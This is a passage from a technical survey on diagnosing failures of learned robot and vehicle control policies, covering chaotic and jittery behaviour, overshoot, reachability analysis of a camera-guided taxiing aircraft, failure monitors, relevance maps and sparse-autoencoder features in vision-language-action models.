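A follow-up paper, *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), stabilises policies after training. It runs a trained policy from 128 starting states, keeps the trajectory with the highest return, and trains the policy further to stay close to it. The table gives results for a task in which a simulated humanoid has to walk and the highest possible return is 1,000. PPO is another common training algorithm.

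| Policy | Largest exponent | Return |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.192 | 920 |
| SAC with GIFT | 0.003 | 940 |
| PPO | 0.012 | 28 |
| PPO with GIFT | 0.005 | 4 |

The most chaotic policy walked well on average, and the PPO policies earned almost no reward despite their low exponents. Chaos may still have contributed to some falls. In one example, the SAC humanoid fell, while the version with GIFT stayed up from the same starting position. But GIFT also teaches the policy to imitate a good run, which could itself prevent falls.

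Young and Pugeault trace the chaos to the reward. The humanoid's reward depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the limbs can move in many ways without lowering the return. If they are right, an engineer could check the reward formula before training for parts of the state that it leaves unconstrained.

Repeating motion can also be the goal, as in walking. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues found stable cycles in policies with memory that had learned mazes and video games. After a disturbance, the policy and its environment soon returned to the cycle. The exponents were mostly negative, whereas they were positive with untrained networks. These tasks involve no motors, but the results show that a periodic orbit can be a sign of successful training.

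### Braking too late

Other failures appear only when the machine starts further from its target than it did in training. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Generalization in Policy Networks*, studied the *double integrator*, an object on a line whose acceleration the policy sets directly:

p' = v, v' = a, with a between −5 and 5.

The fastest way to reach the target is to accelerate fully for half the distance and brake fully for the other half. For an object moving in the positive direction, the switch from accelerating to braking then lies on the curve 10·p = −v². A network of tanh units cannot follow this curve far from the target, because its first-layer units saturate at −1 or 1. The action then depends only on the ratio of position to velocity, so the switch happens along a straight line.

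Suppose this line passes through the target and is ideal for an object that starts at rest 10 units away. An object that starts 40 units away should start braking after 20 units, but it reaches the line only after about 28, so it passes the target at almost 13 units per second and stops about 16 units beyond it.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks trained with four algorithms. They call overshoot unavoidable for large initial errors, but one of their policies, which had a flatter line, stopped well from 40 units away, though it approached slowly from shorter distances. A policy with a straight line must compromise between overshooting from far away and being slow from nearby, so its behaviour depends on the distances used in training.

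One failed network had a worse problem, *dead zones*, where position, velocity and acceleration all have the same sign. An object there speeds away from the target and never comes back.

Input gradients are close to zero when the units saturate, but they are also zero during perfect full braking, so they cannot distinguish good timing from bad. Scores relative to a baseline are more useful in a dead zone. With the target at rest as the baseline, these scores add up to an acceleration away from the target, which is an obvious error to anyone who knows the plant.

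### Jittery actions

*Action jitter* is rapid back-and-forth switching of a policy's commands, as in the Open Ant's vibrating feet. It wears out hardware and can be dangerous when severe, but many reward functions barely penalise it.

Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, measured jitter by splitting the action signal into frequencies. With M_i as the strength of frequency f_i, n as the number of frequencies and f_s as the sampling rate, their score is

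Sm = 2/(n·f_s) · Σ_i M_i·f_i,

so fast components count more. They then trained existing SAC policies further, penalising actions that differed from what a second network predicted from the previous state. For a simulated two-legged walker, the score fell from 0.836 to 0.715 while the return barely moved, from 4,467 to 4,419. The return would not have told an engineer which policy was smoother.

Jitter can even improve performance. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that copy human movements, removing the smoothness terms from training raised the success rate. It also raised the high-frequency share of the action signal to 6.3 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for the baseline, so selecting policies by success rate alone would favour the policy with more jitter.

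A relevance score at one time step can help here if it is the plain gradient. If noise changes the pendulum's angle reading by 0.01 radians, a gain of −15 changes the torque by 0.15 newton-metres, and a gain of −150 would change it by 1.5. Gradient times input would be zero for both gains when the pendulum is upright, because the angle is zero there. Xie and colleagues tested whether their gradient penalty reduces jitter in an ordinary network. In a simulated walk, it reduced the share of the action signal's energy above 10 hertz, roughly the limit of human movement, from 8.8 per cent without any smoothing to 2.1 per cent. In a table-tennis footwork drill, the share fell from 27.1 to 5.6 per cent.

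But the gradient measures only how the policy's commands respond to the state. Commands can also change quickly because the state itself changes quickly, as in a backflip, or because the policy follows a clock. A policy that switched its torque back and forth on a timer would jitter even though its gradient was zero.

Oscillation also depends on parts of the control loop outside the policy. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports that policies oscillated less on real robots when they issued commands less often, because the joints had time to settle before the next command. Holding each command for longer also adds delay, however, so this does not always help. The study also varied the gains of the controllers that drive the individual joints. Stiff, heavily damped joints were the easiest to simulate accurately, but policies transferred less well to the real robot with them. When a policy reacts to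 sensor noise, a stiff joint follows the faulty command closely and moves the robot further from the states the policy encountered in simulation. The policy's gradient does not include the command rate or the joint stiffness, so an engineer has to test for this kind of oscillation with the whole loop running.

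## Reachable sets and the states that lead to failure

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states through the closed loop, forwards or backwards in time, whereas a simulation follows the loop from one starting state. The *forward reachable set* contains every state that the loop can reach from a given set of starting states. It shows whether a machine that starts under normal conditions can ever enter a forbidden state. The *backward reachable tube* contains every starting state from which the loop enters a given failure set within a given time. The loop may be in one of these states several seconds before anything looks wrong.

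The pendulum's motor supplies at most 2 newton-metres, and a lean of 0.5 radians counts as a failure. A rod that starts at rest fails within half a second from any lean above 0.323 radians, within one second above 0.230, and within two seconds above 0.205. The tube grows with the time allowed, and its edge approaches 0.204 radians, where gravity matches the motor's full torque. A Lyapunov certificate covers all future time rather than a fixed period.

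### Following a box of states forwards

Suppose that the rod's angle starts anywhere between 0.08 and 0.12 radians, and its velocity anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 radians per second. These ranges form a box of starting states. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, a simple simulator computes

θ(next) = θ + 0.1·ω,

ω(next) = ω + 0.1·(9.8θ + u).

The crudest method bounds each part separately. The policy's torque lies between −1.9 and −1.1 and gravity's between 0.78 and 1.18, so the next velocity lies between −0.21 and 0.11. This range is wider than necessary because it ignores that both torques depend on the same angle. Substituting u = −(15θ + ω) gives ω(next) = 0.9ω − 0.52θ, which narrows the range to between −0.15 and 0.05. The next angle lies between 0.07 and 0.13.

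Even these exact ranges form a box that is too large. The rod reaches 0.13 radians only if it started at 0.12 with a velocity of 0.1, and its velocity is then 0.03. The new box also contains the state with an angle of 0.13 radians and a velocity of −0.15, which no starting state produces. The next step also starts from this impossible state and adds more impossible states, a growth called the *wrapping effect*.

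After ten steps, the box covers angles from −0.22 to 0.14 radians, but the true range is only −0.073 to −0.005. After 16 steps it extends past −0.5 radians, so the analysis cannot rule out a failure, even though no rod that starts in the original box ever leans more than 0.14 radians.

A better-fitting shape reduces the error, and a parallelogram would follow this linear loop exactly. For nonlinear systems, *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) uses *Taylor models*, which describe each later state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

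### Working backwards from a failure

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the backward tube without fitting a shape around it. It starts with a function l(x) that measures how far a state is from failure and is zero or negative inside the failure set. For the pendulum, l = 0.5 − |θ|. The value function is the closest that the trajectory comes to failure between time t and the end of the period, T:

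V(x, t) = the minimum of l(x(τ)) for τ from t to T.

The tube is the set of states where V(x, 0) ≤ 0. Over one second, a rod at rest at 0.1 radians has V = 0.4, because it never leans further. A rod at rest at 0.25 radians starts outside the failure set, but it passes 0.5 radians after about 0.8 seconds, so its V is negative.

The calculation runs backwards from T. No time remains at that moment, so V(x, T) = l(x), which is the *terminal condition*. One short step earlier, V is the smaller of two numbers: l at the current state, and the value just computed for the state that the loop reaches next. As the steps shrink, this rule becomes the equation

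min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, π(x)), l(x) − V } = 0,

where f is the plant and π the policy. Each step reuses the values from the step before, so the program never has to simulate a whole trajectory.

A standard solver stores V on a fixed grid of states, which avoids the wrapping effect, but the grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 101 points per variable, three variables need about a million points, five need about ten billion and six need about a trillion.

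### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) applied this method to a policy that taxies a simulated Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ, from the image taken by a camera on the right wing. A rule then sets the turning rate to tan(−0.74·p − 0.44·θ), with p in metres and θ in degrees. The policy fails if the aircraft gets 10 metres or more from the centreline.

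With perfect estimates, the linearized loop would have eigenvalues of about −0.22 ± 0.13i per second, so small deviations would die out. But the network's estimates contain errors, and nobody has a formula for the camera's image at each position. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore used the flight simulator X-Plane to render the image at each point of a 101 × 101 × 101 grid of distances, positions along the runway and headings. They ran the network on every image and stored the resulting turning rates. This table was sufficient because the solver needs the policy only at the grid points.

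The tube is an estimate because the team did not check the images between grid points. To confirm individual failures, they simulated the aircraft from states inside the tube. They also computed the tube for an aircraft with perfect estimates. If a state is only in the real policy's tube, vision caused the failure, since the aircraft could have recovered from that state with correct estimates.

Many of these states lay near the edges of the runway, with the aircraft facing outwards. Images taken from these states showed only a small part of the runway, and the network's errors on them were unusually large. The tube was also larger to the right of the centreline, because the camera on the right wing captures less of the runway from that side.

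Another group of failures started 110 metres along the runway, to the right of the centreline. The images showed a painted strip at the side of the runway. The network mistook the strip for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway. When the team covered the strip with a patch in the runway's colour, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same starting state. A relevance map might have highlighted the strip, but it could not have shown that the aircraft would leave the runway.

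At night the tube was smaller in this region because the strip was too dark to mislead the network. To check this, the team pasted the strip from the morning image into the night image and dimmed it in stages. The error in the estimated distance fell as the strip got darker. Elsewhere, darkness caused failures. From one state near the left edge, 190 metres along, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night, when the centreline was hard to see.

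The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a trajectory from every grid point would have taken about 67.5 days. Much of the time saved comes from rendering each image only once, and an engineer could also use the stored turning rates to run fast simulations. Random simulation needed an average of 145 runs to find one failure caused by the strip, or about a quarter of an hour at six seconds per run, so it is the faster way to learn that such a failure exists. The tube also shows which starting states lead to the failure, and the team could compare these states between morning and night.

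They also studied a wheeled robot that navigates offices by camera. It has five state variables, and the team used a coarser grid of about 24 million points. The analysis took 6.5 days, six of them for rendering images and running the network. The robot drove into a glass door, one particular wall and gaps that were too narrow. When the team changed that wall's colour, the network stopped directing the robot into it.

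### A failure monitor and a retrained network

A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), covered five runways, three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. It replaced the grid with a neural network trained to approximate V by satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. This took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 19 for a grid. The learned tube is not a proof either, because the network may be wrong at states outside the sample.

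The team used the tubes to train a monitor, an image classifier that warns of failures during operation. They labelled an image as dangerous if an aircraft starting from that view would leave the runway within ten seconds. They trained the monitor on 240,000 images of three runways in the morning and at night, then tested it on evening images of the same runways and two new ones.

They also adjusted the monitor's alarm threshold so that it would catch 99.5 per cent of a separate set of dangerous images. The table gives averages over the five runways.

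| Alarm threshold | Dangerous images caught | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Adjusted on images like the training data | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Adjusted with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

Catching more of the dangerous images meant raising more false alarms. With the threshold in the second row, the monitor caught 99.9 per cent of the dangerous images on the San Francisco runway, which was new to it, but classified only about 71 per cent of all images correctly. The 99.5 per cent guarantee holds only if the images seen in operation resemble those used to set the threshold, which explains the shortfall in that row.

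The size of the network's errors was a poor substitute for the tube. The team labelled images as dangerous if the estimation error exceeded a threshold, but this marked some states from which the aircraft recovered and missed others where a small error led it off the runway. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Disagreement among five separately trained networks also failed as a warning sign, because in some states all five confidently made the same kind of mistake.

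When the monitor raised an alarm, a fallback controller slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second per image, to a complete stop if necessary. The unsafe share of the state space fell from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. Part of this improvement may come from the ten-second limit, since a slower aircraft takes longer to reach the edge.

As an alternative, the team retrained the network with additional images from the unsafe states of one runway, labelled with the aircraft's true position. This shrank the tube by 20 per cent. On a different runway, in Atlanta, the average estimation error fell by 10 per cent, but the retrained policy did worse than the original in part of the state space. Some runs failed where another runway joined from the right, a situation the added images did not include. An engineer therefore has to recompute the tube after retraining.

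### Allowing for the worst error

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) analysed the taxiing aircraft without rendering images at grid points. They assumed only that the network's errors stay within fixed bounds, and let the error take its worst value at every moment. To do this, they replaced the term ∇V·f in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with its minimum over all permitted errors.

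They chose the bounds from the network's errors on test images. When the bounds cover up to 99.68 per cent of those errors, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead stays on the runway for the full 20 seconds analysed. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor, with the same grid size as before. The guarantee is subject to the grid's numerical error. It covers only one starting state, so it does not contradict the failures from other starting states.

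When the bounds were widened slightly to cover 99.7 per cent of the errors, the original steering rule no longer passed, but rules with other gains did. The calculation also produced the errors that cause each failure. A rule with a high gain on the distance overcorrected when the estimated distance was wrong. A rule with a high gain on the heading let the aircraft drift off the centreline while its estimates showed it aligned.

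The same paper studies a simulated rover that drives around obstacles in the dark. The rover has three state variables, and the error in its estimated position grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights. Its policy is a neural network that imitates a planning program. The team used the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the network's steering at 100 million combinations of state and time. This took about 30 minutes, and solving the equation took another 20 seconds. From the results, they calculated how long the rover can safely keep its lights off from each state.

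For the planning program itself, the tube was compared with 10,000 simulated runs with random errors from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states because random errors push the rover in different directions and partly cancel, whereas the worst errors keep pushing it towards an obstacle.

A simpler test with a single obstacle shows how much the wrapping effect can matter for a neural controller. Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a verification tool that propagates sets of states. They had NNV enclose the set in a box after each step. NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. Their method could prove all the extra states safe.

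### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy's action depends on its memory as well as the current observation. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute reachable sets that track this memory. For networks with ReLU units, the sets can be exact. Each unit that might be either on or off adds a yes-or-no choice to the description of the set, which can double the number of combinations. To limit the computation, the program can keep the choice only for the units where an approximation would lose the most precision, and use straight-line bounds for the rest.

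They tested the method on two carts connected by springs, with four state variables and five time steps of 0.1 seconds. Nine units were undecided by the last step. Keeping all nine choices gave the exact reachable set, and keeping only two gave a larger set containing it. Both the policy and the model of the carts were small recurrent networks, so the results describe the real carts only as well as that model does.

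Zhang and Xu recommend forward analysis for proving safety, because the set of starting states is usually small. If the proof fails, a backward set can show which starting states lead to the forbidden region. In their example, they used the backward set to produce complete sequences of states that ended in failure.

### Repairing a policy after a failed check

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a failed forward analysis to correct the policy. The policy divides the state space into small cells and outputs one fixed action in each. The method follows boxes of states through the plant until one of them might enter the forbidden set, then searches for a different action that would keep that box safe. If there is none, it goes back a step and tries again, because a car about to hit an obstacle may have been going too fast for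 some time. Finally, it looks for a single policy that satisfies all the repairs and leaves every other cell unchanged.

The method produced a proof for all nine policies that the team tested.

| Task | Policies | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 5 | about 13% | about 19 seconds | all future time |
| Docking a spacecraft | 3 | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes | until docked |
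| Steering a car around two obstacles | 1 | 39 | 42 seconds | until the goal |

The cruise-control task has two state variables, relative distance and relative velocity. Repair raised the average return on this task from 2,434 to 3,861, so making the policies safer did not reduce performance. For comparison, the team also trained the original policies further with a reward based on the safety requirement. Each of those policies still had at least one collision in simulation.

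The docking task has four state variables, position and velocity in a plane, and the proof had to cover more than 850 steps. The original policy had failed in about a quarter of the simulated runs from the starting region. The 3,309 changed cells made up less than 0.001% of its cells.

This task comes from an annual competition in verifying neural controllers. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, the report on this year's round, that the competition checks the behaviour of the closed loop, whereas VNN-COMP focuses on networks by themselves. They also caution that the choice of benchmarks favours some tools over others. Kresse and colleagues report that no entry in the 2025 round could prove the docking controller safe for the whole starting region. Their own proofs cover a larger region, but for policies made of cells, which are easier to verify than the competition's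 network.

### Proof, simulation and guided search

A reachability check, like a Lyapunov check, can give a proof, a real counterexample or no decision. It proves safety in the model if the enlarged forward set stays clear of the forbidden states. If the set touches the forbidden states but no known trajectory enters them, the result is inconclusive, as it was for the pendulum's box after 16 steps.

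The car policy in the repair study was one such case. It had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the forward analysis could not prove it safe beyond the third time step. Most simulated runs never came near some of the cells that the repair changed. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original policy had a rare failure in those cells or whether the enlarged sets had produced a false alarm. The simulations cannot rule out a rare failure, because 1,000 runs without one are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

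*Falsification* searches for a real failure, usually by running many simulations and concentrating on those that come closest to violating the requirement. Cyranka and colleagues searched for low returns in a similar way, using an evolutionary algorithm. An engineer can replay any failing trajectory that falsification finds, but the policy may still be unsafe if it finds none.

Reachability can make such a search faster. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, studied ordinary control programs, which choose among several branches at every time step. With k branches and H steps there are k^H possible sequences, too many to simulate one by one. Their method bounds the outcome for groups of sequences, discards the groups that are certainly safe, and sends the rest to a falsifier, starting with the most suspicious. On a water tank and a car engine, this cut the time to find failures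 by up to 98 per cent. The method uses a neural network to model the plant and allows for the model's error, but the controllers were not learned.

Simulation and guided search are the better choice for a first test of a new policy, because one failure is enough to reject it. Reachability analysis is worth the effort when an engineer needs to know every starting state that leads to failure, when sensor errors could combine in ways that random tests rarely produce, or when someone requires a proof. It also needs a plant with few state variables, and the learned policies in these studies controlled plants with two to five. For a walking robot whose policy receives 64 inputs, engineers still have to rely mainly on simulation and search, which can find failures but cannot rule them out.

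## Failures that control analysis cannot see

Control analysis needs a plant model, a manageable number of state variables, and a written requirement to check. If the requirement leaves out something that matters, the analysis can still give an answer that is correct for the requirement as written. For example, a loop can provably settle at a target that nobody wanted, or reach the right target only because of a cue that will be absent in use. Relevance scores are most useful in these cases because they show which inputs a policy uses.

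### A pendulum that balances at the wrong angle

Suppose the pendulum's task is now to hold whatever angle an operator requests, r, within 0.1 radians of upright. The policy receives r as an input. It also receives c, the signal on a spare channel, which in the training simulator happens to carry a copy of the request. Training produces

u = −(15θ + ω) + 5.2·c.

Near upright, the rod then obeys

θ'' = −5.2·(θ − c) − ω,

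so it settles at θ = c. In the simulator this is always the requested angle, and the return cannot distinguish this policy from one with r in place of c. On the real machine nothing drives the spare channel, and its signal drifts to 0.1. The operator requests 0, and the rod balances steadily at 0.1 radians, almost 6 degrees from upright. It ignores every later request too.

The loop passes all the usual checks. The rod's angle, measured from its new resting position, follows the same equation as before, so the eigenvalues are still −0.5 ± 2.2i. The loop still tolerates a 35 per cent loss of motor strength or a delay of about 66 milliseconds. The earlier Lyapunov function also works with θ − c in place of θ. With the motor limited to 2 newton-metres, the certified ellipse is smaller, because holding the lean already takes 0.98 newton-metres. The ellipse still covers a rod at rest anywhere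 between 0.032 and 0.168 radians, and no trajectory starting there comes near the written limit of 0.5 radians.

The input gradients are 0 for the request and 5.2 for the spare channel, so anyone who knows what the two inputs are can see that the policy responds to the wrong one.

However, some scores would hide this problem. In the simulator, gradient times input gives both r and c a score of zero whenever the request is 0, because c is then also 0. The behaviour scores of Beechey and colleagues, calculated from training states, would give r and c equal credit, because each determines the other in those states. Averaging only over realistic observations avoids impossible inputs, but here an impossible input, in which r and c differ, exposes the problem.

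Control theory can also describe this fault. An engineer who requires the rod to settle at r for any value of c can use the same two gradients to calculate that the resting angle changes by 0 per unit of r and by 1 per unit of c. But the engineer must first suspect that r and c might differ, whereas relevance scores cover every input, whether or not anyone suspects a problem with it.

### Networks trained with a hint

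In 2017, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues built a similar fault into game-playing networks for *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They trained networks to copy an expert policy's moves in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. For one group, a few pixels at the top of each image encoded the expert's most likely move. For a control group, the same pixels had random values. After three million frames, both groups scored at or above human level, and the team could not tell them apart by watching them play.

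Their saliency method blurs a small patch of the image and measures how much the policy's output changes:

S = ½·‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where I is the original image, I′ the blurred one, and π the list of scores that the network gives to the possible moves. In all three games, the maps clearly separated the networks that used the hint from those that did not.

The team then showed 31 students videos of one network of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The table gives their answers when asked which network had the more robust strategy.

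| Answer | Without saliency | With saliency |
|---|---|---|
| The network that used the hint | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The control network | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Without the maps, 67.7 per cent of the students thought the hint-using network relied mainly on the ball, while with the maps the same percentage named the hint pixels.

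This is an improvement, though a quarter of the students still chose the wrong network. Everyone also saw the videos in the same order, so some of the gain may come from watching them twice. The hint was an easy case because it was separate from the game. A cue that overlaps with something the policy should use, such as the colour of a road marking, would be harder to recognise as a fault.

The result is compatible with the failures that Atrey and colleagues found. They tested claims about strategy, whereas the hint experiment tests only whether a network uses a certain part of its input, which is what blurring that part measures. Greydanus and colleagues also inferred strategies from their maps, including tunnelling in Breakout, and the later criticism applies to those claims.

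### Relevance that forecast a collapse

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connected relevance to later failures more directly. They added up the relevance of all the pixels belonging to one object, such as the ball, and averaged the totals over a fixed set of 50 images to get the object's share of the network's "attention". Because the images stay the same throughout training, any change in the shares comes from the network. They mostly used layer-wise relevance propagation and repeated the main results with three other methods.

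One study trained ten networks with each of four algorithms on Breakout. DQN and QR-DQN learn to estimate the value of each move, while A2C and PPO also learn a policy directly. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the relevance in the DQN and QR-DQN networks, compared with about 20 per cent in the others. When the bricks were recoloured, the DQN and QR-DQN networks lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO networks played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which together cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the networks.

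Before the change, QR-DQN scored about 400 points, the same as A2C and PPO, so the return didn't predict its failure. Of the studies described here, this is the clearest case of relevance scores indicating which policies would fail. However, it compares only two families of algorithms, and they differ in other ways. For example, DQN and QR-DQN learn from stored experience, which partly explains their focus on the bricks. A high relevance score for the bricks also doesn't show whether their colour, shape or position matters, so the team had to recolour them to find out.

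In a second experiment, Pong had an extra ball that earned no reward. The extra ball still had some relevance to the networks' decisions, and when the networks could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes played the worthless one. No safety requirement would forbid this unintended behaviour.

In the third experiment, on continuous control, a simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. Its policy received camera images and *proprioception*, the arm's sense of its own position and forces. Proprioception got more of the relevance. The buttons never moved, so the policy could have memorised where they were. When the team trained new policies with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, the buttons in the image got significantly more relevance.

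That fits the suspicion of memorised positions but doesn't confirm it. Comparing two groups of trained policies does not show how a policy trained on fixed buttons would cope once they moved. The new policies also did much worse at their own task, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4. If the suspicion is right, control analysis could easily miss the problem, because an arm can be stable while reaching for a memorised spot.

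### Cluttered backgrounds and simulated shock waves

Developers have been checking vehicle controllers this way for years. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) describes a method for highlighting the parts of a road image that determine a car's steering angle, partly to build trust that the network uses the right cues. In *Learning Vision-based Flight in Drone Swarms by Imitation* (2019), a heat map for a drone's velocity commands highlighted the neighbouring drone, as intended, but also a cluttered control room in the background. A map like this doesn't show whether the drone would fly differently without the clutter, but it is a good reason to test this by removing it.

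More recent work uses relevance during training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that sets the two wheel speeds of a small robot car from its camera image. They began with a finished "teacher" policy and computed a map A of how much each pixel contributes to its wheel commands, scaled from 0 to 1. A program then distorts the colours and textures of the image I, while keeping its shapes, to give a second image I_F. The new policy trains on the blend

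I + (1 − A)·(I_F − I).

Pixels that affect the teacher's output stay nearly the same while the rest of the scene changes. An extra penalty discourages the new policy from using regions the teacher doesn't use.

On one unseen simulated track without obstacles, the new policy drove 18 per cent further than its teacher and 2.7 times as far as a policy trained without visual variation. It also drove further than both on a physical robot. On an easier track, it drove only 4 per cent further than the simplest policy and strayed more than twice as far from the middle of the lane. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the relevance map, because the new policy also differs from the others in its image distortions and its guidance from the teacher.

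The method also assumes that the teacher relies on the right visual cues. If the teacher steers by a poster on the wall, the map protects the poster from distortion, and the penalty pushes the new policy to rely on it too.

Control analysis can also miss faults in a simulator, because it often relies on the same simulator that trained the policy. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) discusses controllers that use small air jets to steady the flow over a wing or inside an engine. Simulations of fast flows tend to blur shock waves or make them oscillate artificially, and a policy can learn to exploit these errors. A stability analysis based on the same simulation would then confirm that the controller works.

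Jagtap proposes comparing each sensor's relevance score with the physics. High scores for sensors near the shock suggest that the policy responds to the real instability, while high scores where the flow carries no useful information suggest that it exploits an error. The engineer should then mask individual sensors to check the scores, and repeat the tests in a more accurate simulation and finally in experiments.

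The paper proposes this but reports no trial of it. It would probably catch some errors and miss others. For example, a policy that exploits the blurring of a shock could still have plausible scores, because the blurred shock is in the right place. Only the more accurate simulation or the experiment would reveal the problem.

### Relevance maps of a taxiing network

Researchers have applied both kinds of tool to aircraft that taxi by camera. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) produced explanations with proofs, like those of Bassan and colleagues but with tolerances. Each explanation is a set A of pixels, with a proof that if those pixels keep their values and every other pixel changes by up to ε, the network's estimate moves by no more than δ. The program goes through the pixels one at a time. If a verifier proves that the estimate stays within δ when a pixel varies along with those already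 released, the program releases that pixel too. Otherwise, it adds the pixel to A.

Wu and colleagues trained their own small network to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, using greyscale images of 27 by 54 pixels, and set ε to 5 per cent. In their examples, the explanations mostly follow the centreline and a more distant line. They also include an area at the bottom of the image, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a check for whether the centreline is there. The estimates in six examples were within about 0.2 metres of the true distance.

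The proof does not support the paper's conclusion that modest changes, such as a change in brightness, will not compromise taxiing. The proof holds only if the pixels in A stay fixed, and a change in brightness alters them too. It also covers one image and one estimate at a time, not the aircraft's path.

The reachability study by Chakraborty and Bansal found failures near the runway's edges and at a painted strip that the network treated as the centreline. The two results concern different networks, so they do not contradict each other, but they show what a relevance map can leave out. If a network follows the centreline in most images and a painted strip in one, its relevance map would highlight a line every time. The map of the bad image would look like the others unless the viewer noticed that the line was the wrong one. Someone would also have to pick that image out of a million grid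 points, which the study did using the reachable tube.

A cue can also be harmful in one setting and harmless in another. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a failure monitor that learned to treat side markings as a sign of danger. On some runways, though, a similar view was safe at night because lamps along the centreline helped the network find its position.

The aircraft also shows how much control analysis depends on the requirements people specify. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The reachability study counted a failure only at 10 metres. An aircraft that followed a line painted 3 metres to the side of the centreline would therefore violate Boeing's requirement but pass the reachability study's test.

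*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the taxiing images into bright and dark ones and estimates the network's errors separately for each condition, which gives a more precise analysis than pooling them. Someone has to decide beforehand to separate the images by lighting. The method would not discover by itself that the network depends on, say, the colour of the grass.

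### Features inside large robot policies

Relevance scores divide an action among the inputs. Other methods examine what a network computes between input and action. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) applies one such method, MIND, to three vision-language-action models, which are far too large for the control analyses described so far. MIND monitors a model's internal activity while the robot works and raises an alarm when the activity resembles a failure.

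A layer of such a model outputs a long list of numbers, x, and a single number in it rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of fixed directions u_i:

x ≈ b + Σ_i α_i·u_i.

The strengths α_i are zero or positive, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ·Σ_i α_i, which keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. Each direction is called a *feature*. In OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, about 50 of 16,384 features are active at a time.

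MIND names each feature from a fixed list of facts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closes next". The fact must be true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature is active, and this must also hold on new episodes. For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is active, how often it has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. A statistical model fitted to successful and failed attempts computes a failure score from these records.

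Such features can separate situations that look alike on a relevance map. The bowl may be highly relevant both when the gripper closes around it and when the gripper closes too early. In one failed attempt by OpenVLA, the feature for closing the gripper was active, but no feature for a grasped bowl ever became active. The alarm sounded 32 steps after the attempt started to go wrong.

The table compares MIND with the same kind of monitor applied to the layer's full output. The first number is the probability that a random failed attempt scores higher than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The number in brackets is the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm.

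| Policy and tasks | Full output | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5 on a real arm, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
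| π0.5 on a real arm, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

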